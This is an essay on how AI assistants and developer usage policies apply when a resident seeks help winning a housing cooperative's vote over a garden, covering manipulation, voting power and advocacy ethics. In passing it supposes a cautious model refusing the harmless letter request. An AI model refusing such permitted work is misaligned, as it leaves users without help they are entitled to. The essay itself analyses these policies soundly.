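# How an AI assistant should respond when asked to help win a community vote or deliberation

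## What a community vote is and what people ask for

A community vote is a binding decision that the members of a small self-governing group make by ballot or show of hands. Housing cooperatives hold such votes, and so do residents' associations, union branches, clubs, parish councils (the lowest tier of English local government) and online communities that set their own rules. Such groups are common. Homeowners' associations govern about 51% of homes in the Houston area, according to Community Impact's *What is a homeowners association* (2025). These associations, usually run by volunteer boards, enforce rules and maintain shared things such as pools, parks, gates and lights, within the limits of their governing documents.

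Members of these groups can now turn to an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes and reasons in reply to requests in ordinary language. Local officials already do. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) drew on the ChatGPT transcripts of Lee Spell, the manager of a Georgia city of some 20,000 people, who used the program to write laws, policies and public communications. An ordinary member who has one vote and wants to win is a harder case than an official like Spell.

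### The garden and the car park

Take an invented housing cooperative of 60 households with a shared garden. The members are about to vote on turning the garden into parking. Each household has one vote and a simple majority of votes cast decides. Of the 60, 41 will vote, so 21 votes win. A nine-member board runs the cooperative between meetings and prepares the agenda. One resident wants to keep the garden and, over several weeks, asks an assistant for six things, roughly from the mildest to the most troubling:

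1. a letter to all households making the case for the garden;
2. rebuttals to the arguments for parking;
3. notes on each neighbour, with what they care about and what might move them;
4. a count of who is likely to vote which way;
5. messages for supporters to send under their own names;
6. a plan for the agenda, covering when the vote happens, which options appear and in what order.

The ranking is loose: a letter that cites an invented parking survey does more harm than an open proposal to postpone the vote, and an informal tally is harmless. But the further down the list a request is, the harder it is for other members to see the help and respond to it. Every household can read the letter and reply, while only the resident sees the notes. Neighbours who receive messages from five supporters may not realise that one person commissioned them all, and a clever agenda can largely decide the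 result before anyone has argued. AI developers' published rules are relevant to several of these requests, though the developers did not write them with cooperatives in mind.

### Counting preferences and exchanging reasons

A vote counts preferences, so a household that has studied the drainage plans for a month has the same weight as one that has not read them. A deliberation is a discussion in which members exchange reasons to reach a decision, with or without a vote at the end.

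The political scientist Jane Mansbridge studied how people made decisions in a Vermont town of 350 adults and in a crisis centre whose 41 paid employees ran it on extremely egalitarian lines. In excerpts from *Beyond Adversary Democracy* (1983), reprinted by the Context Institute, she distinguishes "adversary" democracy, in which people expect their interests to conflict and let the majority rule, from "unitary" democracy, in which they assume a common interest and reason together until they agree. Majority rule can leave the same minority losing every time. A group used to consensus finds it hard to admit that its members want different things, so it keeps the status quo or informally forces the minority to go along. Mansbridge also thinks that frequent use of adversary methods weakens people's habit of treating others' good as their own. If she is right, even an entirely truthful campaign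 does some harm in a friendly cooperative when it is polished to win.

Gutmann and Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, set a standard for the talk itself. People who want to bind others by a decision owe them reasons that those others can understand, and that anyone looking for fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject. The discussion aims at a decision that holds for a time and stays open to challenge afterwards. Their main example is the American debate before the Iraq war, a long way from a car park, but what they say about losers carries over. People accept an unwelcome decision more readily when others have considered their claims on the merits, and when they have some chance of reversing it later. (The second is thin comfort to the garden's supporters, since few cooperatives dig up a new car park.)

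A community still needs a vote after it has discussed an issue. *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List, 2017) reports that political theorists widely accept that democracy is more than voting. Yet Mansbridge argues in *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* that good deliberation should also bring real conflicts of interest into the open, and that negotiation or a majority vote then has to settle them. A household with two cars and a household with none may understand each other and still disagree. The resident is therefore entitled to want 21 votes, but some ways of getting them damage the discussion that the other 59 households also depend on. For example, a false rumour about flooding might add three votes, but it would leave everybody else arguing about something untrue.

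### What sets small groups apart

Campaigners in a public election mostly address strangers, but the resident knows the voters by name, and probably knows who is behind on the service charge, who was widowed in the spring and who cannot bear a quarrel. The philosopher Robert Noggle wrote in *Manipulative Actions* (1996) that much of the everyday wrong people do each other is manipulation, especially when the victim is a friend or someone they love, and that people who would never steal or assault anyone often manipulate others. In a community vote, people have a motive to influence each other and years of knowledge about how to do it.

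These people also have to go on living side by side. Gutmann and Thompson recommend what they call an economy of moral disagreement, in which each side looks for the justification that least widens its differences with opponents, so that the two can still work together on other matters. In a cooperative, the same households will soon have to agree on something else, such as who pays to fix a leaking roof.

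Outside oversight is limited. Texas statutes set standards for homeowners' associations on meetings, records and voting rights, but no state agency oversees the associations or investigates homeowners' complaints. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* suggest talking to an attorney. In England, the ombudsman for local government declined in October 2025 to investigate a man's complaint about his parish council. The grounds given in *Buckinghamshire Council (25 014 389)* (2025) were that the larger council had handled his concerns without apparent fault and that the ombudsman has no power to investigate parish and town councils. According to the ombudsman's fact sheet *Town and parish councils*, the ombudsman may be able to review how the larger council's monitoring officer considered a complaint about a parish councillor, but will not look into the events behind it. A member who suspects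 foul play in a small vote will therefore often have to convince the neighbours or pay a lawyer, and if an assistant drafts something deceptive for such a vote, there may be nobody whose job is to catch it later.

### How much one vote matters

Suppose the resident votes for the garden and the other 40 voters are each equally likely to vote either way, independently of one another. The resident's vote decides the outcome exactly when the others split 20 to 20. Those 40 votes can fall in about 1.1 trillion equally likely ways, and about 138 billion of them are even splits, so the chance is 12.5%, or one in eight. For *n* other voters, *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) gives a close approximation, √(2/(π*n*)). With 40,000 other voters, the chance is about 0.4%, or one in 250. On the nine-member board, where the other eight would have to split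 four to four, it is 27%.

The resident will be trying to change other people's votes too, and each household that switches sides moves the margin by two. On the same coin-flip assumption, the garden loses by five votes or fewer about 30% of the time, and three households switching to its side would reverse any of those defeats. A slightly misleading message may therefore change the result by misleading only three households, while in a national campaign it would have to mislead thousands of people.

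Gelman and colleagues call the coin-flip model "obviously unrealistic", because people have leanings and their votes are correlated. Even a small lean makes a great difference in a large electorate and hardly any in a small one. If each voter has a 51% chance of choosing one side, the chance of a tie among 40 voters falls only from 12.5% to 12.4%, while among 40,000 it falls from one in 250 to about one in 750,000. The cooperative's 12.5% is a rough estimate, because it would also shift up or down if neighbours talked to each other, had settled their views years ago, or formed a bloc, a set of members who agree to vote the same way.

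Election records suggest that the chance of casting a decisive vote falls faster as electorates grow than the coin-flip model predicts. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the model against American and European results and found that the chance falls roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, rather than 1/√*n*. A thousandfold increase in voters therefore cuts the chance about 1,000-fold, compared with 32-fold under the coin-flip model. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, counted one in 89,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, that went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. One-vote margins were rarer in larger elections. Lucas (2026), in *Think Your Vote Doesn’t Matter?*, cites a count of 94 American elections decided by one vote between 2018 and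 2025. All these figures come from public elections, so they support the claim that a vote is more likely to be decisive in a smaller electorate, but they can't be used to calculate the chance for 41 households.

### Advocacy, persuasion and manipulation

Advocacy means openly making the case for one side. The resident's signed letter is advocacy, and there is nothing dishonest about it, since readers can see which side it takes and look for the other. Persuasion, in the narrow sense philosophers use, means changing someone's mind by offering reasons they can weigh and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. An advocate can do either, so the resident could persuade readers with a real price quote for the paving work or manipulate them with a made-up one.

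Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) starts with ten everyday tactics that a man called Irving might try on a woman called Tonya after reasoning with her has failed. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will scorn her, play up one of her fears, nag, or sulk. Philosophers usually distinguish such tactics from rational persuasion and from coercion, which leaves a person no acceptable alternative, but they don't agree on what the tactics have in common.

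One old idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they work as claimed, but nothing that Irving does. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, offer a more usable version, in which manipulation is hidden influence that its target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This fits the resident's notes on the neighbours rather well. A mother who receives a message about safe places to play does not know that the resident picked the subject for her from a file.

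Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, excessive guilt, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King emphasize pressure, and describe a patient who is unconvinced about a drug but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978 and defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work. He lists features such as secrecy and exploiting vulnerabilities, which an influence can have to varying degrees, with no sharp line between manipulation and other kinds of influence.

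These accounts differ sharply on nagging. Suppose the resident asks the assistant for a fresh message every evening to a neighbour who leans towards parking. Each message makes the same honest plea for the garden and adds that the pleas will continue until she agrees. After nine evenings she gives in. On the hidden-influence account, nobody has manipulated her, because she saw what was going on. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum accept this result. They hold that a person who yields knowingly has acted on a bad reason, and that one who could not resist has been coerced. The trickery account also has difficulty calling this manipulation, because the messages gave her no false belief. For those who stress pressure, it is a clear case of manipulation. Rudinow would ask whether the resident chose nagging because this neighbour cannot stand conflict.

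The disagreement matters in practice because a rule against deception alone would let an assistant write all nine messages. A definition like Rudinow's, which also counts exploiting a weakness, covers the nagging whenever the resident is relying on the neighbour's dread of a quarrel. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain why both deserve one name. This is probably tolerable for judging requests. Anne Barnhill, whom the entry quotes, argues that applied ethics often needs no agreed definition and does better to identify which feature of an influence prompts the complaint, then ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. For the nightly messages that feature is their number, and for the notes on neighbours it is secrecy.

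Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The usual counterexample is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. In ordinary cases, though, most people think manipulation can wrong someone even when it benefits them, and a common explanation is that it interferes with their making up their own mind. The resident may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that all 60 households will be happier with a garden. That belief is a good reason to write the letter, but it does not excuse tricking a neighbour into agreeing.

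## What AI developers' published rules say

A usage policy lists what customers may and may not do with a developer's models, and a behaviour specification sets out how the models should act. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish both.

The usage policy binds the resident. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, and Anthropic may warn, limit, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. According to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, the company looks for violations with automated classifiers that flag suspicious use and with a team of investigators. The behaviour specification is for the model, which usually knows only what the user has typed. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.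 Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

A user can break the usage policy without the model having done anything wrong. For example, the resident might ask for an honest letter and then deliver it with a neighbour's signature, and the model would have no way of knowing. Safeguards also sometimes block people who have broken no rule, and Anthropic notes that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

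### OpenAI's rule against targeted manipulation

OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to provide anything "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". This rule is at "root" level, the highest in the document, so neither a business building on the model nor a user can switch it off. Political content for a broad or unspecified audience is acceptable on any topic, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. This is the wording of 27 October 2025, and OpenAI has since published a version dated 18 August 2026, which may differ.

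OpenAI gives much of the detail in worked examples. The assistant should write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice in an election. It should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among British 18- to 25-year-olds by dwelling on their economic worries. The example closest to the garden vote is a request for a letter that "plays on my neighbor John's insecurities" to turn him against the mayor. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant declines to target a specific person or exploit his insecurities, then offers to draft a persuasive letter that isn't personally targeted.

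Playing on insecurities is manipulation on most accounts, since it exploits a weakness. But OpenAI also lists a letter "targeted at 32-year-old Black men" to win their support for abortion bans, and that request involves neither a lie nor a weakness. In its commentary on the rule, OpenAI says it restricts help with strategies and messages aimed at specific audiences. It therefore seems to rule out tailoring (fitting a message to an identified person or group) in politics, even when the message is honest. OpenAI says it is being cautious because its models are becoming more persuasive, and that it is exploring ways to allow more.

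The caution also applies when people ask for arguments tailored to themselves. In another example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. OpenAI wants the assistant to give him neutral information on the subjects he cares about and the general case for the other candidate, but no argument built around him. The company explains that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. The resident could try this by writing "I'm a retired nurse with a bad hip and I'm leaning towards parking, so talk me out of it". OpenAI also considers it a mistake to flatly refuse the father's request.

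### OpenAI's limits on campaigning

OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. In June 2026, the company's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defined campaigning as generating or distributing messages at scale for or against "a candidate, political party, or ballot measure". The restrictions apply to all users, not only official campaigns. Their stated purpose is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

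The article allows campaigners to use ChatGPT to summarise research and polling, plan events, analyse data and write internal memos. They may also use it to brainstorm slogans and help with speeches, scripts and talking points, as long as a person will deliver them. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts, posts or comments at scale, or to automate sending them. They may not use it to write individualised messages for distribution, even if a human reviews each one first, or to work out which voter should get which message. OpenAI also bars fake endorsements, fake voter letters and other astroturfing, which means making a campaign by a few people look like independent support from many.

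In practice, the article treats helping a speaker differently from producing messages. A candidate may have ChatGPT polish a speech for a hall of 500 people but may not have it write 500 different emails, even though the argument would reach the same number of voters. Everyone in the hall hears the same speech, while the emails can differ from reader to reader without anyone noticing. OpenAI does not give this reason, but it would explain why individualised messages are unacceptable even when a person reviews them.

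### How Anthropic narrowed its ban

Anthropic started with broad rules on politics and has narrowed them since. Its *Acceptable Use Policy*, in force from 15 September 2023, banned political advocacy, lobbying and targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. These bans were in a list of prohibited business uses, so they didn't clearly apply to a private person writing a letter. Other bans, such as those on disinformation campaigns and misleading comments, applied to everyone.

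Anthropic's ban on advocacy began to apply to all users in June 2024, when the company merged its rules for businesses and consumers. The *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position" and soliciting votes for a political entity. Whether that covered a letter about a shared garden depends on how broadly "political" is read. The announcement, *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), omitted that word and paraphrased the rule as a ban on advocating a specific candidate, party, issue or position. Taken literally, that would have stopped Claude from helping anyone argue for any position. Anthropic presumably did not intend this, since the announcement was discussing lobbying and campaigning, but the wording shows how easily a rule for elections can extend to ordinary disagreements.

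Anthropic narrowed its blanket ban the next year. It explained in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that the ban had seemed appropriate when the risks of AI-generated political content were unknown. It said it still took those risks seriously, but users had reported that the ban also hindered policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic prohibited only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes or targeted voters, so honest advocacy became acceptable. The remaining prohibitions included "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and artificial political movements that misrepresented their source or scale.

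The version in force since 12 November 2026 drops the rule on personalised targeting, as Rijo (2026) pointed out that day in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*. Rijo also noted that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas under the previous text it acted when it learned of one. A new section collects the rules on deceptive campaigns. Users may not create fake personas or impersonate real people to mislead others about where a message comes from or how widely people hold a view. They also may not hide who sponsors a message meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", or spread content through outlets that only look independent.

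Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published that October, explains why the company added the new section. State media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had been using Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but in rules scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section covers deceptive activity of any kind, political or commercial. Anthropic described most of the year's changes as clarifications, and those to the elections section as continuing refinements it has made in every version.

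These two changes have opposite effects on community votes. The old targeting rule, which described the resident's third request, for notes on each neighbour, almost word for word, has been removed. The rules on deception, however, now plainly apply outside politics. Neither change had much to do with cooperatives. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that people broke the company's election rules in about 0.002% of conversations, or one in 50,000. It is unclear whether a dishonest request about a residents' ballot would have counted towards that figure.

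Additional guidance covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves by using websites and other software. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* bars using an agent to manipulate online polls or voting systems, to impersonate private individuals without their consent, or to build profiles of people based on their sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. None of these items mentions politics.

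### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's constitution*, written mostly by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Claude should behave. It dates from January 2026 and relies more on judgement than on lists of prohibited requests. A passage quoted in thezvi's post *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* supports a high standard of honesty because honesty is a core part of human ethics, and because Claude's position and influence differ from any person's in ways that make it matter even more. The same post mentions Anthropic's category of "performative assertions", which includes playing devil's advocate. A persuasive letter that Claude drafts for the resident also seems to fit this category. Claude is not lying when it argues for the garden at the resident's request, even if it would weigh the matter differently in its own voice. An invented flood report in the letter would still be unacceptable,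 because the neighbours would read it as fact.

The constitution also offers a test for manipulation. According to *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude should see a red flag if it is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or in a way it expects would upset the person if they found out. This test concerns Claude's own influence, chiefly on the person it is talking to, whereas a resident who sends a message Claude wrote is influencing the neighbour with Claude's help. But the test is easy to apply to the resident too. The resident would be happy, or at worst slightly embarrassed, for all 60 households to know that an assistant had helped with the letter, but few people would be happy for a recently widowed neighbour to find a file headed "what might move her".

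The constitution's warnings about power apply less well to community votes. Under the constitution, Claude should be suspicious of its own reasoning if it becomes convinced that helping one entity gain "outsized power" would be good. That passage suits a coup or a monopoly better than a parking dispute. The chair of a cooperative who uses an assistant to keep members from voting is abusing the position, but the chair's power is not outsized.

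### Which rules reach a cooperative

Neither company mentions housing cooperatives, clubs or residents' associations in these rules, so whether a rule applies to such groups depends on a few words in that rule.

| Rule | Words that set its reach | Does it cover the garden vote? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: targeted manipulation | "political views" | Unclear |
| OpenAI: scaled campaign messages | "candidate, political party, or ballot measure" | Unclear, probably not |
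| OpenAI: profiling and classifying individuals | No mention of politics | Yes |
| Anthropic: fake personas and astroturfing | "how widely a view is held" | Yes |
| Anthropic: hidden sponsorship | "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers" | Probably |
| Anthropic: disinformation | "a group, entity, or person" | Yes |
| Anthropic: falsehoods about elections | "political and electoral contexts" | Unclear |
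| Anthropic: agents that manipulate votes | "online polls, voting systems" | Yes, if an agent does it |

In ordinary English, "other decision-makers" includes the 41 households who will vote, since they make the decision. But the phrase comes straight after "officials", so a lawyer might argue that it means only people in a similar position, such as company directors. It would then protect the nine-member board but not the other members.

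Whether a rule applies also depends on the kind of group. Rules about political views and public officials clearly apply to parish councils, which are part of local government. If the parish owned the garden, the resident's campaign would plainly be local politics. Because a cooperative owns it, it is unclear whether those rules apply, even though the neighbours and the argument about cars would be the same.

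### The six requests

Both companies accept open advocacy to a broad audience, Anthropic since September 2025, but OpenAI's help article might prohibit the letter to all households. If the garden vote counts as a "ballot measure", then an email to 60 households is a campaign email, and the article prohibits those at scale without giving a number for "scale". OpenAI probably didn't have sixty copies of one signed letter in mind. Yet a cautious model could refuse this request, the mildest on the list, while agreeing to draft a speech with the same content for the members' meeting.

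Rebuttals raise fewer problems. OpenAI allows even professional campaigns to get talking points, and points for the resident to make at the meeting fall into that category. Anthropic's disinformation rule prohibits misleading claims about people, groups, events and procedures in any setting, so the resident may not have Claude invent a survey in which most households oppose parking, or misstate the cooperative's quorum rules. A rebuttal that humiliates the neighbour who proposed the car park would break a different rule, against shaming or bullying individuals. The nightly pleas to a neighbour who cannot bear conflict might also count as harassment under that rule, even though each plea is honest.

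The rules are least consistent on the notes about each neighbour. OpenAI restricts using its tools to profile people or classify them by personal traits, with no exception for small groups. The Model Spec also requires the assistant to refuse to reveal private or sensitive information about people, even when it is available somewhere online. But the resident already knows these neighbours and may only want to organise that knowledge, and the Model Spec allows some reworking of sensitive material that the user has supplied. Whether the assistant may then suggest what would persuade each person depends on whether their views are political, as John's were.

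Anthropic's current rules are looser on this point. They prohibit compiling dossiers on people in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them, and building profiles for sale or disclosure to others in support of a prohibited use. A private file for winning an argument about parking doesn't obviously do any of that. If an agent compiles the file, though, the guidance on agents rules out profiles based on personal circumstances, and being widowed in the spring is surely one. It would be odd if the resident could paste the details into a chat but could not ask an agent to collect them from the residents' online group. There is some sense in the distinction all the same, since an agent can gather things the resident never knew. (Data protection law may also apply.)

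Neither company's rules prohibit a plain count of likely votes. OpenAI explicitly permits campaigns to organise and analyse data. Anthropic prohibits scoring people by trustworthiness or social behaviour, but a list of what people have said they will do is very different. The count would conflict with OpenAI's rules if the resident asked the assistant to infer sensitive attributes or to use the list to decide who gets which message. The restriction on targeting messages applies only to political campaigning.

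Whether the messages for supporters break the rules depends largely on who the supporters are. If the resident makes up three households, or signs for neighbours who never agreed, that is astroturfing, which both companies forbid. If five real neighbours ask for a draft, read it, agree with it and send it, the messages involve no fake persona or impersonation. But readers may think the five wrote independently, when one person started all of it. Anthropic's rule against concealing sponsorship might apply if the resident tells the five not to say where the text came from, though "sponsorship" usually suggests an organisation or someone paying. A line at the bottom saying that the garden group drafted the message would remove the doubt.

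The published rules contain almost nothing about setting the agenda. Anthropic prohibits disrupting "electoral or civic processes" and discouraging participation through deception or intimidation. Suppose the resident asks for a plan to hold the vote in the second week of August, when the families with two cars are usually away. The plan doesn't deceive or threaten anyone, or disrupt the count. OpenAI's usage policies forbid "demobilization", which might describe the purpose of the August date, but the help article doesn't define the word. The rules also don't cover choosing which options appear or the order in which members vote on them. A false statement about the notice period would break Anthropic's disinformation rule, but someone who knows the procedure well can set the agenda to their advantage without lying.

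### Broad and narrow readings of "political"

Several of these results depend on whether a cooperative's vote is political, and there is a good argument that it is. People who share property are governing themselves by ballot, under written rules, and are bound by the result. The decision can affect residents' daily lives more than the choice of a mayor. OpenAI's commentary refers to protecting "civic conversations", which is a broader category than elections. A letter that plays on John's insecurities seems to wrong him equally whether it is about the mayor or the car park. A small vote is also easier to tip, and there is nobody outside to investigate afterwards.

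The wording favours a narrower reading. "Ballot measure" is an established term for a question put to the public at an election, and it appears alongside "candidate" and "political party". The Model Spec also introduces its limits as a "currently comprehensive snapshot" of the cases in which the assistant should hold back, and OpenAI could have included every group that votes if it had wanted to. Its reason for restricting campaigns, that society needs time to adapt, concerns public life and has little to do with a vote among 60 households.

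There is a practical argument for the narrow reading as well, and I think it is the stronger one where advocacy is concerned.

OpenAI's help article, read broadly, would prohibit individualised messages for distribution, perhaps including a batch of notes that each answer a different neighbour's question about drainage. This reading has no obvious limit, since it could also apply to votes in book clubs, allotment societies and families choosing a holiday. Anthropic introduced a sweeping rule in 2024 and withdrew it the following year after users complained that it blocked legitimate work.

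Scale complicates the narrow reading, however. A paving contractor might use an assistant to campaign for car parks in 300 housing associations at once, with messages tailored to each household. None of these votes is a public election, but the operation closely resembles the campaigning that OpenAI wants to slow down. Anthropic's rules on deceptive campaigns should cover it if the contractor hides its involvement, but probably not if the contractor is open about who it is.

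The companies' reasons for their rules suggest that where a rule applies should depend on what it protects. Rules against lying, impersonation and exploiting weaknesses protect the recipient of a message, so they make as much sense in a cooperative as in a national election. Limits on the volume of campaign messages make little sense for one resident writing to neighbours who can reply in person, because those limits protect public debate among strangers. Anthropic's 2026 policy already partly follows this approach, since its rules on deception cover every setting and it no longer has a general ban on personalised targeting.

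This approach would give clear answers on the letter, the rebuttals and the fake supporters. The assistant would also refuse to play on John's insecurities about parking, though OpenAI's rule, read literally, may not require that. An honest message written for one identified neighbour is harder to judge. OpenAI is cautious about tailoring partly because its models are becoming more persuasive, and a neighbour is as open to persuasion as a voter. Neither reading of the rules would cover the August meeting.

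## Whether the assistant should take the user's side

The developers' published rules mostly cover what an assistant must not write. They don't specify how hard it should try to help the resident win, or whether it owes anything to the other 59 households. It could serve the resident wholeheartedly, as a speechwriter would. It could look after the interests of the whole group that has to live with the decision. Or it could stay neutral in contested votes and give everyone the same balanced information.

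### Serving the user as an advocate

Nobody expects a speechwriter to put the opponent's case. Lawyers have the most developed defence of this one-sidedness, which *Undercutting Justice* (Agmon, 2020) sets out before attacking it. If each side's lawyer makes the best available case, the two sets of biases tend to cancel out, and an impartial judge hears the strongest arguments for both. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, whom Agmon quotes, thought it unrealistic to expect a judge to identify intensely with each side in turn and then distrust the resulting arguments. An assistant that tried to argue for the garden while looking after every car owner would probably write a weak letter.

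The user also has a claim to loyalty. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that under the law of agency, someone who acts on behalf of another person (the principal) must act for the principal's benefit and may not exploit gaps in the instructions to serve someone else without the principal's consent. Conversational AI currently has no such duty to its users, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). Still, an assistant that quietly weakens the resident's letter out of concern for the neighbours deceives the person it claims to be helping.

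Lawyers' loyalty has limits. Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person, but they generally have no duty to tell opponents things that would help them. Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, which covers statements to a court, is stricter. It also requires lawyers to correct material falsehoods they have already told and to point out legal authority directly against their client that the other side has missed. In the cooperative, such rules would let the assistant leave the garden's winter flooding out of the letter, but not report a £60,000 paving quote as £90,000. A letter about what the cooperative's rulebook permits would also have to mention a clause that favours parking.

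It is not always clear whether bluffing about a bargaining position is acceptable. Under the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others*, a stated settlement position is ordinarily not a statement of material fact, but misstating a cost figure is not permissible posturing. A lawyer could therefore say that the garden's supporters will never accept a single parking space when they would settle for six. An assistant should be warier of that claim, since neighbours are not professional negotiators and may believe it.

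The philosopher Arthur Applbaum doubts that a professional role can excuse very much. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) imagines a country called Badland, where everyone deceives and manipulates for personal gain. In neighboring Roland, people do the same things, but everyone acts for a client and takes pride in serving that client faithfully. The example casts doubt on whether acting for a client can make it right to do what would be wrong to do for oneself. Having promised to serve the client doesn't justify such conduct, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. The good of the system doesn't justify it either, since an institution may have reason to allow conduct that the people inside it still ought to avoid.

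One of his examples is a campaign strategist who smears an opponent. Even if voters expect politicians to deceive them, they may not have consented to it, and it is a poor excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. The same objection applies to an assistant that invents a flood report and justifies it by saying that the parking side can always reply. It doesn't apply to the honest letter, because the resident would do nothing wrong by writing it alone. Being an advocate gives the assistant a reason to work for one side, but it doesn't justify using methods that would be wrong for the resident to use.

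A cooperative also has no judge. The households that weigh the arguments themselves stand to gain or lose parking spaces, and nobody enforces rules of evidence.

### Looking after the whole group

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree, and many theorists since have judged decisions partly by the discussion behind them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* sets out the standard that people owe reasons to those they bind, so asserting power by bargaining or voting is not enough. On this view, the assistant has obligations to the neighbours even though they are not its users, because the result will bind them and the assistant is helping to change their minds.

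In a modest version, the assistant owes the neighbours only the chance to judge for themselves, so it keeps the figures accurate, gives their source and avoids methods that work only if readers don't notice them. In a more demanding version, the assistant would weigh the resident's request against the good of all 60 households and help only as far as the two coincide.

Mansbridge's work counts against the demanding version. She wants conflicts of interest in the open, and *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* argues that some of them cannot be merged into a common good without distortion. Mansbridge, Bohman and colleagues (2010), in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy*, allow self-interest in deliberation if fairness limits it and people aim to avoid coercion, though they accept that nobody fully achieves this aim. They also count some negotiation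 as deliberation, such as when the parties look for terms that serve both. "My children play there" and "I can't carry my shopping from the next street" are therefore good things to say at a meeting. An assistant that rewrote either as a claim about the good of the community would make the discussion less honest.

The assistant would also be guessing, because it has heard from only one household, probably one with unusually strong feelings. The other 59 households never asked it to represent them.

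### Staying out of contested decisions

The argument for restraint is that members should decide for themselves. They know the building and will live with the result, while the assistant has never seen the garden and its developer has no stake in it. Three households changing their minds could decide the vote. An assistant that wrote for neither side could still explain the quorum, summarise the parking proposal and list the main considerations, and it would give every household that asked much the same answer. Members would also not have to read a stack of polished letters from both sides.

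Refusing to help leaves existing advantages in place. A resident who writes English as a third language may have no other help in a dispute with a retired barrister, who does not need an assistant to argue for parking. Boards also usually have more practice at drafting than the members who oppose them.

Balanced information suits other requests better. A board that sends out a briefing in the cooperative's name is writing for both camps, and it would abuse its position by making the document one-sided. A member who hasn't decided how to vote should also get both sides.

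### When the opponent has the same assistant

A lawyer acting for both the supporters of the garden and the supporters of the car park would normally have to withdraw. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes similar duties for conversational AI, under which an assistant should disclose a conflict of interest, eliminate it or refuse to help. If having users on opposite sides counted as a conflict, a popular assistant could rarely help anyone argue for anything, because some other user nearly always wants the opposite.

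The conflict is milder than a lawyer's, though. In ordinary use, the assistant can't see the parking side's conversation while it works on the garden letter, so the situation is more like two speechwriters with the same training than one lawyer with two clients. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bargained with each other for a week on behalf of 69 employees with things to sell. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants rated the deals as about equally fair to both parties, though in a vote, unlike a market, one side has to lose.

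Confidentiality means that each side's plans stay in its own conversation. If the resident asks what the parking supporters are preparing, the assistant should not reveal anything it has learned from them or let that information shape its advice. It also can't promise that the other side isn't using it, and should say that they may be and that it has no way of knowing. Shared accounts need more care. If the cooperative pays for one workspace, and the garden group's draft is in the same folder as the parking group's tally, the assistant should warn the resident that others can read what they enter, before they share anything confidential, and suggest a private account for campaigning.

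Equal effort means giving every user the same willingness, care and standard of honesty. The letters need not be equally strong, because the facts may favour one side. But an assistant takes sides if it adds three caveats to the parking letter and none to the garden letter, or if it offers an unprompted second draft only to the garden group. Each user sees only one letter and would not notice the difference, so the developer has to look for it with paired prompts.

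### Members with worse help or none

Agmon objects that the courts' one-sided lawyers serve justice only if both parties have lawyers of adequate and roughly equal quality, or at least an equal opportunity to get them. When people buy representation on the market, richer parties tend to get better lawyers, and the lawyers' biases no longer cancel out. Nobody guarantees this equality in a cooperative either.

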